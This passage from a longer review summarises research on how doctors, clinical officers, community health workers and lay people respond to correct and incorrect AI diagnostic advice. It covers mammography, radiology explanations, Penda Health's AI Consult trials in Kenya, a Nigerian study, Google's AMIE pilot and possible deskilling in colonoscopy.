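The same problem affects a well-known study of mammograms by Dratsch and colleagues, which Sánchez describes. Twenty-seven radiologists assigned each of 50 mammograms to a standard category of suspicion, with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which helped build trust. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct but only 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 79.7% and 19.8%.

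| People | Wrong advice compared with | Difference in accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lay people judging moles, with written explanations (Xu and colleagues) | no AI | −21 points |
| Doctors diagnosing skin diseases (Xu and colleagues) | no AI | no more than about 2 points |
| Inexperienced radiologists (Sánchez) | right advice | −60 points |
| Moderately experienced radiologists (Sánchez) | right advice | −57 points |
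| Very experienced radiologists (Sánchez) | right advice | −37 points |

Much of the apparent conflict comes from the studies' different comparisons, which can make doctors look resilient or vulnerable to AI errors on the same data. The doctors in Xu and colleagues' study gained 21.5 points across all the images but almost nothing on those the AI got wrong, which implies a gain of about 27 points on those it got right. If the researchers had compared wrong advice with right advice, as in the mammogram study, they could have reported that AI errors lowered doctors' scores by about 27 points.

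The radiologists and the doctors in Pakistan also had far more correct answers that wrong advice could change than the doctors in the skin experiment did. The source of the errors differed too, since the image model made its own mistakes, while researchers wrote the errors used in the Pakistan trial.

*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites a simulated study in which 223 health professionals were significantly less accurate with wrong AI recommendations than without AI. It also cites evidence that junior trainees and non-specialists agree with wrong output more often. According to *Black Box Warning*, clinicians in one study from before chatbots accepted a machine's wrong diagnosis of atrial fibrillation, a heart rhythm disorder, in a quarter of cases. Experts can therefore be misled too, though probably less often than beginners.

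### Which explanations help doctors

An explanation might let a doctor check the AI's reasoning, or it might only make a bad answer more convincing. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (2026), Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues compared three formats of advice from GPT-4 among 101 radiologists in the United States. Each radiologist diagnosed 20 patients from a short description and at least one scan. Three groups each received one format, and a control group worked without AI.

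The "followed" columns show how often radiologists gave the same diagnosis as GPT-4. The ranges depend on whether its explanation was right or wrong.

| Format | GPT-4's accuracy | Radiologists' uplift | Followed right diagnosis | Followed wrong diagnosis |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Diagnosis with little or no explanation | 75% | 5.0 points (margin −1.8 to 11.8) | 81% to 90% | 25% to 31% |
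| List of five possible diagnoses | 65% for the first | 2.5 points (margin −4.0 to 9.0) | 75% to 88% | 63% to 80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 points (margin 5.3 to 19.2) | 91% to 94% | 30% |

Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helps doctors find and correct the model's errors. Radiologists who saw this reasoning accepted wrong diagnoses much less often than those who saw the list of five possible diagnoses, but about as often as those who saw little or no explanation. They did better than this last group partly because they accepted more right diagnoses, and partly because GPT-4 made fewer mistakes when it reasoned step by step.

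The evidence on whether reading the reasoning has a separate benefit is mixed. Step-by-step reasoning kept its advantage when Spitzer and colleagues adjusted for whether GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were right. It had no clear advantage when they included only the patients for whom all three formats were equally right or wrong, but this excluded the patients for whom the format mattered most. GPT-4 was wrong about only four to seven of the 20 patients, depending on the format, so one or two unusual cases could have changed the result. Some radiologists may also have made the same mistake as GPT-4 without its influence.

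The list of five diagnoses may have done badly because it looked complete. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that doctors who see several named options are less likely to think of others. GPT-4's first choice was wrong for seven patients, and the list included the right diagnosis for only three of them, so choosing another option from it often wouldn't have helped.

The effects were similar for radiologists with more and less than 12 years' experience, and for generalists and specialists. But all of them were qualified, with almost 14 years' experience on average. The difference between 10 and 20 years in radiology may matter much less than the difference between a radiologist and a lay person.

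Written reasons made lay people in the mole experiment more likely to follow wrong answers, but step-by-step reasoning doesn't seem to have had this effect on radiologists. This may be because radiologists can compare each step with the scan and with what they know about the disease. It may also be because the explanations differed, since GPT-4 explained its own diagnosis while GPT-4V had to justify an answer it was given. Testing both kinds of explanation on both groups would separate these possible causes.

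Explanations may also help dermatologists. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* found that dermatologists trusted an AI more, and were more confident in their own diagnoses, when it gave its reasons. Greater trust and confidence help only if the AI is right or the dermatologists can tell when it is wrong. A later eye-tracking study, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues, 2025), reported an improvement in accuracy as well. A review cited in *Dermoscopy at an Inflection Point* found 37 studies of explainable AI for skin cancer images, but only three had measured how the explanations affected people's performance or confidence.

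### Committing to an answer first

Xu and colleagues also randomly assigned whether participants gave their first answer before or after seeing the AI's output. Those who saw the output first then reconsidered their answers with it hidden, so everyone answered twice. The order made no clear difference to the accuracy of the second answers for either lay people or doctors.

Seeing the AI first may still have affected deference. The share of deferential lay people was an average of 8.4 points higher, though this could be due to chance. Among doctors, the largest increase was 19 points, with written explanations. The "deferential" label has the weaknesses described earlier, but they should affect both orders about equally, so this comparison is fairer than the one between doctors and students.

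The trial by Everett and colleagues, by contrast, favoured showing doctors the AI's analysis first. Spitzer and colleagues also cite research in which suggestions improved diagnosis if they came before doctors formed their own hypotheses, but hardly helped afterwards.

Both findings make sense if seeing the AI's answer first mainly increases its influence. Suppose it makes lay people adopt the AI's answer in 50% of cases instead of 30%. If they are right 70% of the time on their own and the AI is right 83% of the time, their average accuracy rises by less than three points. On the cases the AI gets wrong, their accuracy falls by 14 points. An experiment could easily miss the small average gain and still detect the much larger loss.

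Whether people should commit to an answer before seeing the chatbot's therefore depends on their role. If the chatbot is much better than the student with the headache at judging symptoms, committing to "hangover" first could make him reject advice that would save him. A doctor whose job is to catch the chatbot's errors has more reason to write down her own diagnosis first, because otherwise it may not be an independent check.

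### Showing people which answers to doubt

A reliable warning beside doubtful answers could make people less likely to follow bad advice without discouraging them from following good advice. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested such a warning in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. The 72 participating doctors, who all had AI training, could consult ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations on six cases. Three of the recommendations contained deliberate errors.

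Half of the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, and an accuracy rating and a traffic light for each recommendation. Each rating was the average of ratings by three language models from different families. These doctors scored 7.6 points higher than those who saw only the recommendations (margin 1.4 to 13.9).

The warning may have made the doctors more careful, but it also gave them three more opinions. It would probably help less with errors that all the models make. Planted errors may be unusually easy to catch, because the other models wouldn't be expected to repeat them. The trial also can't separate the effect of the traffic light from that of the benchmark score.

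The warning has not yet been shown to help lay people, though they might find a red light easier to use than a medical argument. A model's own confidence seems less useful to them. In the mole experiment, people who saw only the AI's diagnosis and its confidence still lost 14.6 points when the diagnosis was wrong.

### Why weaker performers gain most and can lose most

Zewe reports that the people who deferred most to the AI were those who did worst without it. Simple arithmetic can explain why they also tend to gain most on average. If people adopt the AI's answer in a fixed share of cases, chosen at random, then:

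uplift = share of answers adopted × (AI's accuracy − person's unassisted accuracy)

Suppose the AI is right 80% of the time and everyone adopts half of its answers. A person who scores 40% alone rises to 60%, and a person who scores 70% rises to 75%. The weaker person gains four times as much, even though both use the AI in the same way.

When the AI is wrong, the same arithmetic makes the stronger person lose more. The weaker person falls from 40% to 20%, while the stronger one falls from 70% to 35% because she had more right answers to lose. If weaker performers lose more, there must be another cause, and the most obvious possibility is that they defer to the AI more often.

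The mammogram study fits this explanation. Under the same simple model, the difference between a reader's scores with right and wrong advice equals the share of suggestions the reader adopts. That share is 60% for the inexperienced readers and 37% for the very experienced ones. The model also implies that, without help, the inexperienced readers would have scored about 49% and the very experienced ones about 72%. These estimates are rough because the model assumes that readers adopt right and wrong suggestions equally often. If very experienced readers are better at recognising wrong suggestions, they may adopt more than 37% of the right ones.

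Some of the link between deference and low ability comes from how researchers define the groups. In the mole experiment, deferential participants scored 65.8% before seeing the AI, and the others scored 72.5%. Participants counted as non-deferential only if they ended up right about at least one of the two moles that the AI got wrong. One extra right answer out of 12 adds 8.3 percentage points to a score, so the definition alone could produce most or all of the 6.7-point difference. Sorting people by their unassisted scores creates a similar problem, because those scores partly reflect luck.

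Xu and colleagues think that knowledge accounts for much of the real difference. A doctor can use an explanation to test a diagnosis she already has in mind, while a lay person may form his opinion from the explanation. If a chatbot tells the student that his headache and sensitivity to light are typical of a hangover, he may well believe it. A doctor knows that both symptoms also fit bleeding in the brain. If they are right about the role of knowledge, a clearer explanation won't protect the student unless it also includes other possible causes of his symptoms.

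Written explanations may have had the largest effect on lay people partly because they are easy to read. A heat map takes some effort to interpret, while a few fluent sentences supply an interpretation and may change what people think they see in the picture. The doctors who deferred most also did worse on a three-puzzle test of critical thinking. This suggests that habits of thought may matter as well as medical training, though such a short test is a crude measure.

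Deferring to an AI that is more accurate than they are can also be sensible for people who can't tell when it has made a mistake, because they lose less when it is wrong than they gain when it is right.

To find out which account is right, researchers could give lay people, students and doctors the same images and record their answers before and after the AI's advice. They could tell some participants that the AI is right 90% of the time and others that it is right 60% of the time. People who defer sensibly should follow the AI much less often when told the lower figure, particularly if they are good at the task themselves. If people defer mainly because the explanations are fluent, they will keep following the advice even when they know how often the AI is wrong.

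## Results with real patients, and skills after the AI is withdrawn

Most of the studies described so far used written cases or photographs, but in a clinic someone has to question and examine the patient. NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second sight of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) describes a four-month-old boy who came to a clinic in Nairobi with a fever and a stuffy nose. Vyonne Njeri, who saw him, thought he had a cold. An AI tool that reviews her notes recommended checking his heart because his heart rate was high. She listened with a stethoscope, heard a whoosh and referred him to a specialist, who confirmed a heart defect.

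### What written cases leave out

The tool could suggest listening to the boy's heart, but Njeri had to do it. The suggestion depended on someone having recorded his heart rate. A vignette would probably give both the heart rate and the whoosh, so it would not test how well a clinician examines patients or keeps records.

Clinicians also have less time and more responsibility in practice than in an experiment. The doctors in the first GPT-4 trial had an hour for up to six cases and treated no real patients. A clinician in practice may have other patients waiting, and is accountable for what she prescribes. That could make her more careful with an AI's advice, or more willing to order a test just in case.

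Serious illness is also much rarer in a clinic than in most sets of vignettes. A clinician may see hundreds of patients with colds for every one with a heart defect. If the AI raises false alarms about many of the colds, she may have stopped reading its alerts by the time it correctly flags a heart defect.

Researchers studying real patients have no answer key. They can ask doctors to review the notes, but the reviewers see only what the clinician wrote down. They can have a second doctor examine the same patient, or compare the treatment with laboratory results, which works only for diseases that have a test. They can also wait to see whether the patient recovers, but most colds get better whatever the clinician does. *A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare* (2026) describes a trade-off between outcomes that are easier to link to the AI and outcomes such as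 deaths, which mean more but have many other causes.

### Alerts in Kenyan clinics

Njeri works for Penda Health, which runs primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Most of its clinicians are clinical officers, who have three years of training and a supervised internship. They have less training than doctors, but they diagnose and prescribe on their own.

Penda's tool, AI Consult, uses GPT-4o and runs in the background of the electronic medical record. Whenever a clinician leaves an important section, such as the diagnosis, AI Consult checks the notes, usually in under three seconds. A green tick means it found no problem. A yellow bell marks a moderate concern, which the clinician can open or ignore. A red warning appears as a pop-up that the clinician has to acknowledge, though she can keep her original decision.

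Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, studied almost 40,000 visits to 15 of the clinics. Penda gave the alerts to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians at each clinic. A panel of 108 doctors then reviewed the notes from 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had the alerts. The error rates below are approximations calculated from the reductions the paper reports for the last seven weeks.

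| Kind of error | Without alerts | With alerts | Relative reduction (margin) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| History and examination | 28% | 19% | 32% (22% to 41%) |
| Choice of tests | 35% | 31% | 10% (1% to 19%) |
| Diagnosis | 35% | 29% | 16% (7% to 24%) |
| Treatment | 57% | 50% | 13% (7% to 18%) |

The alerts had much less effect at first. AI Consult also ran silently for the control group, so the researchers could see which warnings those clinicians would have received. At the start, both groups left red warnings unresolved in 35% to 40% of visits. Penda then had colleagues coach the clinicians who received alerts, and told each clinician how they compared with the others. The coached group's rate fell to 20%, while the control group's stayed at about 40%. Treatment errors fell by only 4% in the first month, before the coaching, so the later results reflect the alerts and the coaching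 together.

Reviewers who read the same notes often disagreed about whether they contained an error (kappa 0.22 to 0.29). Random disagreement would tend to hide a benefit rather than create one. A more serious problem is that an alert may only prompt a clinician to write down something she had already asked about, which would make the recorded history look better without changing the patient's care. This may explain part of the large fall in history errors, but it is less likely to explain the fall in wrong prescriptions.

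Eight days after the visit, 3.8% of the patients whose clinicians had alerts said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others. That difference could be due to chance, and fewer than 40% of patients answered the follow-up call. OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, paid for the study and took part in the analysis.

### A randomised trial of patients' recovery

A smaller study soon afterwards had much more complete follow-up. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics to work with or without AI Consult, and enrolled 9,691 of their patients. Researchers who didn't know which group each patient was in phoned the patients after 3 and 14 days. The main outcome was treatment failure, which included coming back with the same symptoms, needing unplanned emergency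 care, and harm from a missed diagnosis or a wrong prescription.

Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the control group. After adjustment for differences between clinics and between clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, with a margin of error from 45% lower to 8% higher. Neither result shows a clear benefit. The adjustment may have changed which group did better because the two groups were spread unevenly across the clinics. One clinic supplied 1,088 patients to the AI group and 401 to the control group, while another supplied 90 and 585.

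Agweyu and colleagues designed the trial to detect a large benefit, a fall in failures from 2% to 1%. It was too small to detect a modest one. With about 95 failures expected in each group, chance alone could easily change either count by nearly 20. The researchers estimated that the likely effect ranged from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more.

A result like this doesn't rule out a reduction in errors. Suppose alerts prevent treatment errors in 70 of every 1,000 visits, as in the earlier study, and one in 20 of those errors would have led to a failure within two weeks. The alerts would then prevent 3.5 failures per 1,000 patients, too few for this trial to detect. Agweyu and colleagues estimate that detecting modest differences in rare events such as deaths would take more than 100,000 patients.

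The trial did confirm that the notes improved. Expert reviewers read 2,000 of them, and the odds that they judged the diagnosis appropriate were 1.74 times as high with AI, and 1.71 times as high for the treatment plan. The University of Birmingham based its headline *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* on these ratings. But the researchers found no clear difference in how often clinicians prescribed antibiotics correctly or diagnosed high blood pressure. Spending on antibiotics was 15 cents lower per patient with AI, while running the model cost four cents.

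The clinicians also often didn't fully follow good advice. The panel reviewed 1,000 red warnings and considered the AI's advice mostly or definitely safe and appropriate in 92% of them. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 20% of cases, partly in 57% and not at all in 23%. The panel considered their response justified in 28%. Since nearly all the advice was sound, most of the unjustified responses must have been cases where clinicians didn't follow it fully.

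Clinicians sometimes accepted bad advice too. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026, *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*) reviewed an older version of the tool, which clinicians had to open with a button, and found harmful advice in 115 of 1,469 visits. In 67 of those 115, at least part of the harmful advice reached the final notes. But clinicians made no changes in response to the AI in 62% of all visits, so they may seem to have preferred its bad advice to its good advice.

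That comparison is slightly unfair to the clinicians. In 37 visits, the "harmful advice" included leaving out an important possible diagnosis. A clinician who had also overlooked that diagnosis and changed nothing would appear to have adopted the AI's mistake. The researchers followed up these cases and found no resulting harm to patients.

### Community health workers in Nigeria

In parts of Nigeria, the only clinicians patients see are community health extension workers, who have a three-year diploma focused on prevention, basic treatment and referral. In *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026) tested whether a language model could improve the plans of 21 of these workers at two clinics in Kano.

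A worker questioned and examined each patient and wrote a plan. The AI commented on the plan, and the worker could revise it. A doctor then examined the same patient separately and provided the treatment, so the AI's advice never affected anyone's care. The doctor then compared the worker's plans from before and after the AI's comments, usually without being told which was which. The researchers also offered tests for malaria, anaemia and urinary infection to patients with suitable symptoms, whether or not anyone had ordered them.

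The workers changed their prescriptions for 54% of the 660 patients, and said the AI helped them provide better care in 95% of visits. The doctors who had examined the patients saw little improvement. They found errors in 64% of the original plans, and that share was 0.9 percentage points lower after the workers used the AI (margin of error from 4 points lower to 2 points higher). Slightly fewer plans left out a necessary drug, but the workers ordered more tests that the doctors considered useless.

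The workers revised their own plans, so some of this small improvement could have come from taking a second look. They also knew that a doctor would treat the patient, so they may have worked less carefully than usual.

Three academic doctors read the records of 59 selected patients without examining the patients themselves. They judged that the AI lowered the share of plans with an error by 16 percentage points. The doctors who had examined those patients put the reduction at four points, which could be due to chance. With so few patients, chance may also explain some of the disagreement between the two groups.

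Much of the disagreement concerned patients with high blood pressure. The AI often recommended more care for it, and the academic doctors expected this to help more than the treating doctors did. The academics had more training and may have understood the long-term risks better. But the treating doctors had met the patients and may have doubted that these patients would keep taking their tablets. A study that used only one of these groups of doctors could have reached a very different conclusion.

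The laboratory results were mixed. The AI led workers to drop 30 malaria tests that would have been negative and one that was positive. In that case, the AI had told the worker to make sure the test was positive before starting treatment, but the worker removed the test and kept the malaria drug. The AI also led workers to add 27 tests for anaemia, of which only one was positive. That is below the 11% rate the researchers found when they tested all patients with suitable symptoms, though with so few tests the difference could be due to chance.

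To check whether the workers had filtered out the AI's worst suggestions, Abaluck and colleagues then used GPT-5 to sort the suggestions by whether each would bring the worker's plan closer to the doctor's. From their counts, the workers followed 37% of the suggestions that would have brought the plan closer and 34% of those that would have moved it further away. Like the participants in the Oxford trial, the workers were hardly better than chance at picking the good suggestions. The doctor's plan is a reasonable standard because the doctor had more training and had examined the patient, though the plan isn't always right.

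Incomplete notes were part of the problem. When the researchers gave the model the doctor's description of the patient instead of the worker's, its suggestions about tests improved, but it still made more than one suggestion per patient that would have moved the plan away from the doctor's. In *Assessing the potential utility of large language models*, Menon, Shimelash and colleagues (2025) plan to use recordings of community health workers' consultations in Rwanda, which should include details that written notes leave out.

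### Patients who talk to the AI first

AMIE, Google's conversational system, collects the information itself. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* describes a test at a primary care clinic in Boston in 2025. Up to five days before an urgent appointment, 100 patients answered AMIE's questions in a text chat, and AMIE told them what might be wrong. Their clinician received the conversation and a summary before the visit. The analysis covers the 98 patients who attended their appointments.

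A doctor watched every chat through a shared screen and could stop it if, for example, the patient became distressed or the advice might cause harm. No doctor had to stop a chat, but even if 3% of such chats needed stopping, there would be about a 5% chance of seeing none in 100. The clinic had also ruled out emergencies beforehand, and the researchers excluded pregnant patients and people with mental health complaints. The preprint mentions three times when the supervising doctor clarified or corrected something. Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026) reports corrections or additions by doctors in up to six chats.

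Eight weeks later, three doctors used the records to decide what had been wrong with each patient. AMIE's list of up to seven diagnoses included the right one for 90% of patients, and its first choice was right for 56%. These figures may be too high, because the clinicians had received AMIE's list before they made their own diagnoses. For 52 of the 98 patients, no test confirmed the final diagnosis. For example, if a clinician agreed with AMIE's suggestion of a sinus infection and the patient got better, AMIE would count as right even if the patient had only had a cold.

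Other doctors compared AMIE's plans with the clinicians' plans without being told who had written them. They found no clear difference in safety or in the quality of the diagnoses, but they rated the clinicians' plans as more practical and better value for money. The clinicians had the advantage of having met the patients and, in most cases, read AMIE's notes. Those who read the notes found them helpful for preparing in 33 of 44 visits, according to Live Well News. Because every patient used AMIE, we can't tell from this study whether the chats led to better care.

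Having a doctor watch every chat also saves little of the doctors' time. Google has therefore explored asynchronous oversight, in which a doctor reviews the AI's work after the conversation, according to Google Research's *Collaborating on a nationwide randomized study of AI in real-world virtual care*. This takes less time, but the reviewer depends on what the AI asked. If the AI never asked the student how quickly his headache came on, a doctor who reads a neat summary about a hangover may not notice the omission. A study of this kind of review should count how often doctors go back to the patient with a new question, as well as how often they correct the plan. The randomised study that Google's article describes in its title could provide the comparison group that the Boston study lacked.

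### Whether people lose skills or learn

An AI that improves people's work may make them worse at working without it. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. In a Polish study that Sánchez reviews, doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of the colonoscopies they did without AI before their clinics began using it routinely, and in 22.4% of those they did without it afterwards.

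The doctors may have lost some skill, but a comparison of two periods can't rule out other causes. Once a clinic has the AI, staff may use it for the patients most likely to have adenomas, which leaves healthier patients to be examined without it. The patients may also have been younger in the second period, or the doctors busier. Differences like these can be large. Doctors without AI found adenomas in 20% of patients in one randomised trial that Sánchez cites and in 40% in another. Sánchez therefore treats the Polish result as a warning sign that needs further testing.

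Even if AI did cause the fall, the doctors may still have been able to recognise adenomas. They may have become used to a computer marking suspicious spots and searched less carefully when it was off. If so, concentrating harder might solve the problem within days, whereas lost skill would take practice to regain. To separate AI's effect from the other causes, researchers could randomly assign doctors to work with or without AI for several months, then have all of them examine randomly assigned patients without it. Repeating the test a few weeks later would show whether any loss lasts.

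The Penda study by Korom and colleagues, which had a control group, suggests the opposite. Over the study, the share of visits in which the AI's first check of any section produced a red warning fell from 45% to 35% among clinicians who received the alerts, but stayed at 45% to 50% among those who didn't. The first group had apparently learned to avoid some mistakes before the AI pointed them out. Warnings about the history alone followed the same pattern. These come early in a visit, so the AI's help earlier in the same visit can't easily explain the drop.

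However, the AI was still switched on, and the AI itself judged the improvement. Clinicians may have learned to treat patients better, or only to write notes that don't trigger a warning. The clinicians who left the most red warnings unresolved also got worse again towards the end, and Korom and colleagues suspect they had stopped paying attention to the tool.

The timing of the AI's input may help explain why people might learn from one tool and lose skill with another. Penda's clinicians wrote their entries before the AI commented on them, much as a teacher comments on a trainee's work. In colonoscopy, the AI marks suspected polyps while the doctor is still looking, so she gets less practice at finding them herself. This explanation is tentative because the two studies differ in almost every other way.

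A trial with medical students could directly test how practising with AI affects their later performance without it. One group would practise on cases without AI, another would see the AI's answer first, and a third would answer before seeing the AI's comments. All three would then take a test without AI on new cases, ideally weeks later. Scores during practice aren't enough, because students who copy the AI's answers may do very well until they have to work alone.

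### Which findings from written cases hold up in clinics

The strongest evidence from real patients is for AI that helps doctors read images. In a Swedish trial of almost 106,000 women, cited by Sánchez, doctors who read mammograms with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women and had 44% less reading to do, compared with 5.0 per 1,000 when two doctors read each mammogram in the standard way. Cancers that appeared between screenings were no more common with AI (1.55 against 1.76 per 1,000). The trial didn't measure whether fewer women died.

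| Finding from written cases or photographs | Evidence from real patients |
| --- | --- |
| AI helps doctors detect disease in images | Confirmed in randomised trials of mammography and colonoscopy |
| AI improves clinicians' written plans | Confirmed by reviewers of notes in Kenya, but doctors who examined the patients in Nigeria saw little improvement |
| Clinicians leave good advice unused | Confirmed in Kenya and Nigeria |
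| People struggle to tell good advice from bad | Supported by the Nigerian study, though with the doctor's plan as the standard |
| AI can reach the right diagnosis through its own questions | Supported by the Boston study, but without a comparison group or an independent diagnosis for many patients |
| AI alone makes better plans than doctors | Not confirmed in Boston, where the clinicians' plans were at least as good and more practical |
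| Better decisions make patients healthier | Not shown in the Kenyan trial, which could have missed a modest benefit |
| Chatbots don't help lay people choose the right level of care | Not tested in these clinics, where a clinician saw every patient |
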